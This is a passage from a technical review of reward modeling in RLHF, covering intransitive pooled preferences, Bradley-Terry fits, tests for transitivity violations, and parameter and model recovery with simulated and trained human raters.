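| C or A | A | C | C | 67% for C | 50% |

A pool of raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, even when every rater is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a similar example, in which each rater's preferences are transitive but their average is not.

When raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 67%, matching each vote share requires a score margin of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three margins would have to sum to 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the margins around such a cycle must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best compromise is three equal scores. Raising A's score from there improves the prediction against B but worsens the prediction against C by more.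 The average loss is 0.693, the same as for coin flips, while a model free to give each pair its own probability would reach 0.637. The equal scores would lead a reader to conclude that raters don't care which response they get, although none of them is indifferent.

### Why pooled training yields an average win rate

Training produces scores even when no set of scores fits the judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how those scores rank the responses. They consider "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others. This is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a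 voter ranks lower.

The reason is visible in the condition for minimum loss. Setting the derivative with respect to A's score to zero gives

$$\sum_{Y \ne A} p_{AY} = \sum_{Y \ne A} \sigma(r_A - r_Y)$$

The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's total win rate, but not necessarily any single vote share. The right-hand side grows with $r_A$, so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher score. In the three-group example, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the scores are equal. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) derive a version of these equations with a small penalty on large scores.

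An average win rate can put two responses in the wrong order even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher average win rate against the other two responses, at 70% compared with 60% for A.

| Pair | Vote share | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
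| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B therefore gets the higher score, and the model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A. The vote shares satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and fail only the strong version. A developer might reasonably like B as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the model's prediction for A against B is still wrong.

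Raters can also exploit the averaging by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A all claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, pooled training creates incentives to misreport.

A win rate also leaves out how much each rater cares. "Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of an admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. These users outvote the students to whom the information matters a great deal. If users instead rated each response's usefulness numerically, ordinary regression would recover the average usefulness, including the large benefit to the minority.

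### Near-duplicate responses change the scores

A response's win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with, so it can change when the mix of responses changes. Procaccia and colleagues tested this with descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. They used a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to simulate three types of rater. Of these raters, 40% ranked the topics romance, art, food; 30% ranked them food, romance, art; and 30% ranked them art, food, romance.

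The researchers created two data sets of 1,000 comparisons each. One used the three topics, and the other added restaurant descriptions, which nearly duplicate the food descriptions. They trained small neural networks on each data set and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance scored highest with the original data, but art scored highest with the restaurant descriptions added.

The simulated raters' assigned tastes explain the switch. If raters treat restaurants exactly like food, the average win rates against other topics are as follows.

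| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 55% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 57% |
| Food | 45% | 47% |

Art beats food 70% of the time and romance beats food only 40% of the time, so doubling the food descriptions raises art's score and lowers romance's, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, and with this correction the topics' average scores hardly changed. They caution that the experiment does not show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not divide so clearly by topic.

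The experiment also suggests a check that needs no information about raters. If one set of scores fitted every pair, changing how often each kind of response appears would not change the scores, apart from estimation error. A researcher can test this by training the reward model on two different mixes of responses and comparing the scores. Estimation error alone will cause some difference, so the researcher should also train on two random samples of the same mix and see whether those scores differ less.

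### Telling violations from sampling error

Counting cycles is a poor test because chance produces many of them. If three responses are equally good and one rater judges each pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive even though the true vote shares are all 50%.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a test that allows for this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They first order the items by average win rate. For every three items A, B and C in that order, they measure how far the probability that A is preferred to C falls below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires, counting zero if there is no shortfall. For example, if A is preferred to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 65%, the shortfall is 5 percentage points. They then average the shortfalls over all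 triples.

Next, they estimate how large the average shortfall would be if a single score could represent the judgments. They fit a curve that converts differences in average win rate into choice probabilities, requiring only that the curve never decreases. They then use it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of choices per pair as the real one. If hardly any simulated data set has an average shortfall as large as the real one, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The test is approximate because it uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores.

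The choices in this study came from seven language models, not from people. Each model compared all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks, picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Nearly all the tests rejected the hypothesis that a single score could represent the choices, and violations remained when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed. The violations varied widely in size, with an average shortfall beyond sampling error of about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, which would hardly matter in practice.

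Chawla and colleagues argue that the violations come from several consistent orderings inside each model, and a mixture of orderings often predicted held-out pairs better than one score did. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B had an excess shortfall of about 3 points on the car dilemmas, where their mixture analysis found only one ordering. When they fitted the mixture to human answers to the same kind of dilemma, about 59% of the weight went to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects law-abiding, high-status people. This is evidence that people differ, but it does not test whether human choices are transitive.

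Song and colleagues also tested language models but found far fewer violations of transitivity. They had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles that psychologists had used to test transitivity in people. They then compared models of transitive choice with an unrestricted model in 600 statistical tests, and only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved versions trained for chat or for following instructions. Each test had only about 20 choices per pair of gambles, so the tests could easily have missed small violations.

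*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when these models were used as judges. Coin flips would produce cycles in at least a quarter of triples, so the judges were far from random, but we can't tell from the rates alone whether the cycles are noise.

A test for violations of transitivity may find none simply because it has too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore starts from the assumption that transitivity fails and looks for evidence that it holds. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. The smallest change that would break weak transitivity is lowering A's share of wins over C to 50%. The test statistic measures how poorly that change would fit the votes. Here it is 4.03,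 just short of the 4.23 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 61 wins out of 100 on each pair, it would be 4.88, which is enough.

Toyoda checked the method on simulated choices with between 100 and 900 comparisons per pair, while typical preference data have only one. The other tests used language models' choices, so they also don't show how often the pooled choices of human raters between chatbot responses violate transitivity.

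### What pairwise choices hide about mixed raters

When a single score fails, the raters may be inconsistent, or they may be consistent but disagree. One inequality can sometimes tell these apart. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so if every choice follows from some ranking, then

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

Song and colleagues tested both this condition and weak stochastic transitivity, and neither implies the other. The three-group example violates weak transitivity but satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed. Shares of 80%, 80% and 55% satisfy weak transitivity but violate the inequality, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.55 is 1.05. No mixture of consistent raters could have produced those shares, and neither could a mixture of groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model.

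Even if the vote shares satisfy the inequality, a researcher can't tell from them what groups the raters fall into. Suppose raters split 50-50 on every pair among three responses. Half might rank them A-B-C and half C-B-A, which makes B everyone's middle choice. Or half might rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, which makes A everyone's middle choice. Both cases produce the same vote shares, however many votes the researcher collects. Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the cases, because a ranking links three pairwise choices to one person. Recording rater identifiers also works if each person judges several pairs from the same set.

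Strong assumptions can sometimes replace that information. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact pairwise vote shares almost always determine the scores and sizes of two groups if each group follows a Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five responses. Counting unknowns suggests why the number of responses matters. Four responses give only six vote shares for seven unknowns (three score differences per group and one group size), while five responses give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites an explicit example of an exception, a mixture that the vote shares do not identify.

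The theorem shows that identifying two Bradley-Terry groups of raters doesn't strictly require rankings of three or more responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes the common claim that identifying types of rater does require them. The theorem is little help with ordinary preference data, though, because they contain too few judgments to give exact vote shares and don't reveal the number of groups.

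Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two raters and two responses, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the average of the raters' own scores, even from unlimited choices by the raters. This is because choice probabilities barely change once a preference is strong. If one rater values A 5 units more than B and the other values B 5 units more than A, the average difference is zero and A's vote share is 50%. If the second rater's difference is 50 units instead, the average favours B by 22.5 units, but A's vote share only drops to 49.7%.

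The votes on a single pair cannot show whether raters are inconsistent or divided into groups with firm, opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, raters with no preference, and shows that a "no preference" option measures their share directly. It also shows how repeated judgments distinguish the first two.

The calculation is simple. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater gives two different answers. If $p$ is each rater's own probability of choosing A, the result of Saravanan and colleagues amounts to

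$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is across raters. Take a pool in which half the raters choose A with 90% probability and half with 30%. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time, while one rater's two answers differ 30% of the time, so the gap is 18 points. If all raters instead chose A with 60% probability, both figures would be 48% and the gap would be zero. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make persistent disagreement look larger than it is.

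### When a single score is good enough

A single score can be a useful approximation even when the tests reject it. Pukdee and colleagues proved that training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. If violations are small or rare, the model will therefore be nearly right for most pairs.

A single score also takes less computation to use. A model that reads two responses together can represent cycles in preferences, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation needed to rank candidates this way grows with the square of their number. Comparing 64 candidates takes 2,016 pairwise judgments instead of 64 scores. If the preferences form a cycle, the developer still has no majority favourite to select.

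*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model on similar grounds, as a smooth approximation of preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. Its training pipeline looks for inconsistent regions of the data and corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This is sensible for building a scoring function but risky for modeling human judgment, because some of those labels may accurately record what a group of raters prefers.

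Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest achievable, into two parts. One part arises because the network treats different responses as the same. The rest, which they call the agreement cost, arises because the scores cannot match the vote shares even for the responses the network does distinguish. The agreement cost would show how well a single score can represent the judgments. When the network distinguishes every response, the lowest possible agreement cost is about 0.057 per choice in the three-group example and 0.111 in the 60–40 example. The 60–40 data are harder for a single score to fit even though they contain no cycle, so the frequency of cycles is a poor guide to how badly a single score fits.

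Dong and colleagues also ran experiments on preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The agreement cost rose as they gave the model a more detailed representation of the items, and the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The rise in total excess loss beyond that level probably reflects imperfect fitting, since the best score based on a more detailed representation can always ignore the extra detail.

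To measure how much loss is added by representing human judgments with one score per response, a researcher could collect five responses to each of many prompts and have 40 people judge all ten pairs. Using half the people's votes, the researcher would fit five scores per prompt directly, without a neural network, and separately estimate ten unrestricted vote shares. The researcher would then compare how well the scores and the shares predict the other half's choices. With 20 people per pair, sampling error adds about 0.025 to the loss of the unrestricted shares and 0.010 to that of the scores. The unrestricted shares would therefore predict better on average only if using single scores added more than about 0.015 to the loss, apart from sampling error. If the shares do predict better, the researcher can use the rater identifiers to test whether separate scores for two or three groups of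 raters remove the difference.

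## Recovering preferences that are known in advance

Even when a single score can represent the raters' judgments, training may fail to find it. A reward model may give long answers high scores because the raters like long answers, or because they like warm answers and the warm answers in the data happened to be long. Nobody has a record of the raters' true preferences to check the model against. Parameter recovery avoids this problem by replacing the raters with simulated ones whose preferences the researcher sets in advance.

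### Simulating raters on the real pairs

A simulated rater consists of a value for the consistency parameter $\beta$ and a rule that gives every response a true score. The rule can be a formula, such as two points for a correct answer and one for a warm tone, or an existing reward model whose scores the researcher treats as somebody's preferences for the test. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take the real preference pairs and delete the human choices.
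2. For each pair, calculate the probability that the simulated rater prefers each response, and draw a choice at random with that probability.
3. Train the reward model on these choices with the same settings as for the real ones.
4. Compare the recovered preferences with the true ones.
5. Repeat with fresh random draws, different noise levels, different numbers of pairs and different simulated raters.

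Three raters, three noise levels, three sample sizes and five repeats come to 135 training runs, so it makes sense to explore with a small network and run only the important cases at full size.

Using the real pairs matters because recovery depends on the comparisons as well as the model. In *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) studied 11 models of how people choose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. They simulated choices under the designs of three earlier experiments and fitted the models to the simulated choices. Parameter recovery was very good for some models and very poor for others, and it also varied with the experimental design.

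More noise usually makes recovery harder, but recovery is also hard when the rater is perfectly consistent. Such a rater always picks the better response, whether it is better by 1 point or by 10, so the choices show the order of the responses but not the distances between them. Strong preferences are hard to measure even with some noise, because choice probabilities barely change once the margin is large. Wilson and Collins advise matching the simulated range to the values found in real data. If a reward model trained on the human choices mostly gives margins between −3 and 3, the simulated raters' margins should fall in that range too.

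More data should shrink the errors, typically halving them each time the number of pairs quadruples. If the errors stop shrinking as the data grow, the pairs probably lack some information that the model needs. The cause could also be a programming mistake, which Wilson and Collins report is a fairly common reason for failed recovery in their experience.

Simulated raters can also have habits that the reward model does not account for. Suppose a rater adds one point to whichever response is on the left, and the researcher randomizes the positions. When one response is truly better by 1, the rater chooses it 88% of the time if it is on the left and 50% of the time if it is on the right. The average is 69%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.80, so the model understates the preference by a fifth. Wilson and Collins found a similar problem with simulated slot-machine players who favoured one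 side, and adding a parameter for the side bias greatly improved recovery of both the learning rate and $\beta$. A developer can add such a parameter to a reward model if the data record which response was on the left.

### Comparing scores instead of weights

When the model is a formula with three weights, the researcher can compare each recovered weight with its true value. A neural network's weights have no individual meaning, so the researcher instead plots the recovered margin for each pair in a test set against the true score difference multiplied by $\beta$. If recovery is good, the points lie close to the diagonal.

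A high correlation between true and recovered margins is not enough to show that a model has recovered the preferences. If every recovered margin is 70% of the true one, the correlation is perfect, but the model predicts an 80% preference where the true one is 88%. Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the recovered values against the true ones, both for this reason and because recovery may work in one part of the range and fail in another.

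Researchers can test a reward model more specifically by changing one feature of a response and holding the others fixed. For example, they can lengthen each response in a set without changing its correctness or warmth. A simulated rater who is indifferent to length gives both versions the same true score, so the reward model should too. Researchers can run the same test on models trained on real choices, but with a simulated rater they know the right answer because they wrote the rater's rule.

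It helps to include simulated raters with unusual tastes, such as a strong preference for short answers. A reward model starts out as a language model and may already favor some kinds of text. If it recovers only preferences that match this bias, that is weak evidence that it learned them from the raters' choices.

### When warmth and length always go together

Suppose raters care about three features of a response. The true weights are 2 for correctness, 1 for warmth and 0 for length, and the rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with

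$$\text{margin} = 2\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + 1\,\Delta_{\text{warm}} + 0\,\Delta_{\text{long}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses on that feature. Now suppose that the warmth and length differences are identical in every training pair, so a response that is warmer by one unit is also longer by one unit. Calling this shared difference $d$, the fitted model's margin is

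$$w_{\text{correct}}\,\Delta_{\text{correct}} + (w_{\text{warm}} + w_{\text{long}})\,d$$

The data determine only the sum of the last two weights, which is 1. Weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 therefore fit exactly as well as the true ones, however many choices the researcher collects. Gradient descent that starts both weights at zero reaches this equal split, because every update changes them by the same amount.

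| New pair | True preference for the first response | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| First is more correct by 1 | 88% | 88% |
| First is warmer and longer by 1 | 73% | 73% |
| First is longer by 1 | 50% | 62% |
| First is warmer by 1 | 73% | 62% |
| First is warmer by 1 and shorter by 1 | 73% | 50% |

The fitted model is right about every pair that resembles the training data, so testing it on more such pairs would not detect the problem. When two responses differ only by one unit of length, the simulated raters split evenly, but the model predicts that 62% will prefer the longer one. A developer who used this model to train a chatbot would reward padding that the raters do not value.

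Parameter recovery reveals the mistake only if the simulated rater's true weights for warmth and length differ. If the true weights had been 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the test would have passed by luck. Wilson and Collins suggest varying the true parameters independently and checking whether the recovered ones are correlated with each other. In this example, the recovered weights for warmth and length would always be equal even when the true ones weren't, which shows that the model can't separate the effects of the two features.

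Adding pairs in which warmth and length do not rise together makes it possible to estimate their weights separately. Pairs that differ only in length or only in warmth work, but more pairs like the existing ones, or pairs that differ only in correctness, will not help. The most efficient are opposed pairs, which compare a short, warm response with a long, cold one. Moving 0.1 of weight from warmth to length changes the predicted margin by 0.1 on a length-only pair but by 0.2 on an opposed pair. If the existing data determine the sum of the two weights, 100 choices on opposed pairs measure the length weight to within about ±0.22. Length-only pairs would require more than 300 choices for the same precision.

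Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation also makes their weights hard to estimate. If the warmth and length differences have a correlation of 0.95, a researcher needs roughly ten times as many pairs to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

### Checking that the right model wins

Model recovery tests whether the data can distinguish between competing models of the raters. In the same example, raters could give correctness a weight of 2 and also give a weight of 1 to either warmth (the warmth model) or length (the length model). The researcher simulates datasets from each model, fits both models to every dataset, and uses a table called a confusion matrix to count how often each model fits better.

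| Simulated raters | Original pairs: warmth model wins | Original pairs: length model wins | Ten opposed choices added: warmth model wins | Ten opposed choices added: length model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value warmth | 50% | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| Value length | 50% | 50% | 7% | 93% |

The two models make identical predictions on the original pairs, so those pairs identify the right model only half the time, as chance would. Ten choices between a short warm response and a long cold one identify it 93% of the time, because raters who prefer warmth choose the warm response with 73% probability and raters who prefer length choose it with 27%. Ten choices are enough because the two models are so simple.

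A confusion matrix gives the chance that a model wins if it generated the data. A researcher with real data usually wants the chance that the winning model generated the data, which can be very different. In one of Wilson and Collins's simulations, the model of a player who presses buttons at random always won on its own data, but it also won on about a fifth of the data sets from the other four models, so a win gave only a 54% chance that it was the source. The most complex model rarely won, even on its own data, but when it did, it was the source 97% of the time. Similarly, if a single-score model beats a two-group model on real preference data, the raters may still fall into two groups, with too little data to detect them.

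### Recovering disagreement as well as average value

A Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A Gaussian reward model gives each response both a mean value $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so it can distinguish a bland response from one that some raters love and others hate. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

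where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that preference pairs cannot determine both quantities. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the first response wins 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers leaves that 76% unchanged. And since raters compare responses only within a prompt, the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt.

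Fang and colleagues solve this by adding absolute labels, called anchors, which record whether the value of a response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. On a normal curve, the mean is then 1 and lies one standard deviation above −1, so the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, and Fang and colleagues prove that this is sufficient in general.

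The researchers tested recovery on simulated data in which each prompt and response was a list of ten random numbers. Fixed nonlinear functions gave each response a true mean and a true standard deviation between 0.01 and 3. The researchers then simulated several votes per pair (they give the number as five in one place and ten in another) and trained small networks on 10,000 examples, averaging the results over 20 runs. The network with anchors recovered both means and standard deviations, but the networks trained on pairs alone did not. Recovery improved with more anchor labels and declined gradually as the researchers corrupted up to 40% of them, but it stayed clearly better than without anchors.

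This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated values followed a normal distribution, as the model assumes, and the anchor labels came from the same distribution as the votes. The study mainly measures recovery by correlation with the true values, and these correlations would be the same if every recovered mean and standard deviation were doubled. Because the anchors are meant to fix the scale, the recovered values also need to be compared directly with the true ones.

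In the experiments on real preference data, Fang and colleagues instead took the anchors from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores. One judge's score for a response contains no information about how much people disagree over it, so the fitted standard deviation may partly reflect how hard the judge's scores are to predict. In one comparison, anchors raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model to 82.1%. But the reward model that supplied those anchors scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so the improvement could simply come from copying a better model.

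### People with a known goal

Simulated raters follow whatever formula the researcher gives them. Teaching people a goal and seeing whether a model can recover it from their choices is closer to real rating. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a game about a delivery van moving around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the game. An ordinary move costs $1, a move on a brick road costs $2, coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. People first learned to play, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short path segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

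The researchers knew the goal but not the rule by which people turned it into choices, so they compared two candidates. Under the *partial return* rule, which most earlier work assumed, people prefer the segment that earns more money. Under the *regret* rule, they prefer the segment that sacrifices less compared with the best possible play. When moves have no random effects, the regret of a segment is

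$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (\text{money earned} + V_{\text{end}})$$

where $V$ is the most money the van can still make from a given position.

Suppose the van is six moves from the destination on ordinary roads, where $V$ is $45. Two moves towards the destination cost $2 and bring the van to a position worth $47, so the regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. Two moves away also cost $2 but leave the van in a position worth $43, so the regret is 4. The partial return rule predicts a 50–50 split because both segments cost $2. If the dollar amounts are not rescaled, the regret rule predicts that 98% will prefer the moves towards the destination.

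The regret rule fitted people's choices better than the partial return rule, by a clear but modest margin. With the true dollar values and only the scale left to fit, the average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in earnings, people also tended to favour the segment that left the van better placed, with rank correlations of about 0.3. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 57% would have a loss of roughly 0.57, so either people's choices were quite noisy or neither rule describes them very well.

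Knox and colleagues also ran a recovery test on 100 randomly generated versions of the game. They used each rule to generate choices and then to recover rewards from those choices. They then checked whether the best strategy under the recovered rewards would also earn nearly the maximum under the true ones. The regret rule did better at every sample size, with and without noise. It also did better with small samples of roughly 20 to 90 human preferences. With about 180 or more, both rules always led to near-optimal play.

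Partial return failed largely because adding a constant to the reward for every move does not change choices between segments of equal length. Adding $2 per move, for example, adds $6 to both segments when each has three moves. But an ordinary move then earns $1 instead of costing $1, so the best strategy is to drive around forever. To fix this, the researchers collected extra pairs in which one segment ended early, so that the added constant no longer cancelled. Without these pairs, the rewards recovered under partial return led to worse play than moving at random.

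They also proved that a perfectly consistent partial-return rater may not reveal enough. Suppose the van can take a safe route worth $0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning $11 and losing $10. The gamble is worthwhile, but would not be if the prize were $9. A rater who always prefers the segment that earned more will rank winning above the safe route and the safe route above losing in both cases. Some noise would help distinguish them. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rater prefers winning to the safe route 75% of the time when the prize is $11 and 71% when it is $9, so enough choices could reveal which prize is on offer.

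### Showing or teaching people the rule

If people don't follow the rule that a model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with the delivery game.

In the Privileged experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each segment on screen, 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. The experiment tests how far people can follow a rule when they have the information it requires, but it isn't practical for ordinary data collection because the researcher must already know the rewards.

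In the Trained experiment, the researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten others to calculate regret, using practice pairs and feedback. They then asked each person which path was better by the measure they had learned. They asked ten controls which path they preferred. Nobody saw the numbers while choosing. Each person judged 50 pairs, and all three groups covered the same 500 pairs. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game but collected their choices in a space game with different rewards.

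| Experiment | Rule | Choices the rule predicts, control group | Choices the rule predicts, after showing or teaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Privileged | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

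Both methods brought people closer to the rule in the original game, but about a quarter of choices still departed from it. In the new game, training in regret had no effect. People in that group found it harder to stay focused and were less confident in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that learning two games and a difficult rule tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices were already fairly close to the regret rule.

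The most instructive failure involved the people trained in partial return. Their choices followed the rule much more closely than the controls' did, yet a model that assumed this rule often failed to recover rewards that led to good play. The probable cause was again the choice of pairs. The researchers had mostly used random segments, and few pairs showed one path reaching the destination early while the other continued. When they added 50 such pairs, labelled by the partial return rule itself, recovery improved at every sample size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all their training improved reward learning, but they mark this case as a failure in their summary of results. As with warmth and length, even raters who follow the assumed rule cannot make up for comparisons missing from the data.

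The groups in the Trained experiment are also not perfectly comparable. The researchers replaced participants who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep. They excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, so some of the difference between groups may reflect understanding rather than adherence to the rule. With ten people per group, one or two unusual participants could also affect the results considerably.

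Most current reward models score a whole response as one step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that partial return and regret largely coincide in that case. The distinction could matter more for long conversations. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may lead to better responses later, so raters might judge it differently depending on whether they consider that later benefit.

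A researcher could run a similar test with chatbot responses by giving people written scoring rules, such as two points for correctness, one for warmth and none for length. If the reward model learns a positive weight for length, either the people's own taste for length affected their choices or the training introduced the weight. Simulated raters given the same rules and response pairs would help tell these apart, because their choices would depend only on the rules.

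### What successful recovery leaves open

Successful recovery shows that the method can find preferences like the simulated ones when it uses these pairs, this network and these training settings. If the model also reliably recovers a length weight of zero from simulated raters who ignore length, a large positive weight learned from real raters' choices is less likely to be an artifact of training.

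Failure to recover a known preference is often more informative than success. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the simulated data come from the model being fitted, which is unlikely to be true of data from people. If a reward model can't recover a preference under these conditions, there is little reason to trust its account of that preference in real raters, unless the simulated preference is so extreme that no real rater is likely to hold it.

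Recovery tests on simulated raters don't show whether real raters resemble them. Ballard and colleagues also fitted their models to real people's choices on different sets of options, and the estimates for the same person generally correlated only weakly across sets. This may be partly due to estimation error and partly due to people choosing differently when the options change. The experiments with known goals provide some evidence about real people, but only those who have learned an explicit goal and passed a test on it. With ordinary raters, the goal and the rule they use to choose are both unknown, and researchers cannot infer both from choices without further assumptions.

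Researchers can find out how much a wrong assumption would matter by simulating raters who violate it. Suppose a quarter of raters choose at random and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A true margin of 1 among the raters who follow the formula then appears as 0.72 in the pooled choices, and a true margin of 2 appears as 1.30. The larger margin shrinks by a larger proportion, so multiplying every score by the same number would not correct the error. Simulations like this can show which violations would do the most damage, but researchers need real choices to find out whether raters violate the model in those ways.

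## Predicting choices the model has not seen

A reward model that recovers the preferences of simulated raters may still fail to predict what real people will choose. Researchers test the model's predictions against held-out human choices. The result depends on which choices they hold out, which scoring rule they use, and how predictable the raters are.

### What to hold out

The easiest test is to hold out a random tenth of the preference pairs, but a model can pass it without learning much. In PRISM, participants scored up to four responses to their opening prompt, and four scores make six pairs. If A beat B and B beat C in the training data, A must beat C in the test data, because all three results come from the same three scores. A network that has memorised the first two results can infer the third without having learned which new responses the rater would prefer.

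| Held out | What good predictions show | What training and test data may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | The model can fill gaps among familiar responses | The same responses, prompts and raters |
| Whole prompts, with their conversations | It can predict the same people on new questions | Raters and the writing styles of particular language models |
| Raters | It can predict other people from the same pool | Prompts given to several people, and writing styles |
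| Response-generating models | It can predict choices among unfamiliar kinds of response | Prompts and raters |
| Occasions | It has learned preferences that last beyond one session | Nearly everything except the date |

A developer who will use the reward model on a new language model's answers to new users needs a test that holds out prompts, raters and response sources together. Changing them one at a time as well makes a failure easier to explain. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared professional designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs with those of three existing image scorers and six general models prompted to act as judges. The best of the nine agreed with the majority of five designers on 54.3% of pairs, barely better than chance, although its developers had trained it on over 640,000 human comparisons. But the raters, the kind of image and the criteria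 all differed from those in its training data, so we can't tell which difference lowered its accuracy.

Testing whether a reward model predicts choices made on a different occasion requires the same people to come back. A researcher could train the model on some of the choices from one session, then compare its accuracy on the remaining choices with its accuracy on new pairs that the same people judge a month later. Lower accuracy on the later choices would suggest that the model had learned something temporary.

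### What reward models memorised in two data sets

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how differently a reward model treats pairs it has and hasn't trained on. They used PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment, in which each person picks the best of four responses from one language model. On each data set they trained 25 small reward models, leaving each rater's choices out of the training data for five of them. A pair's memorization score is the average probability of the recorded choice under the 20 models trained with that rater's choices, minus the average under the five trained without them. For example, averages of 95% and 60% give a score of 35 percentage points.

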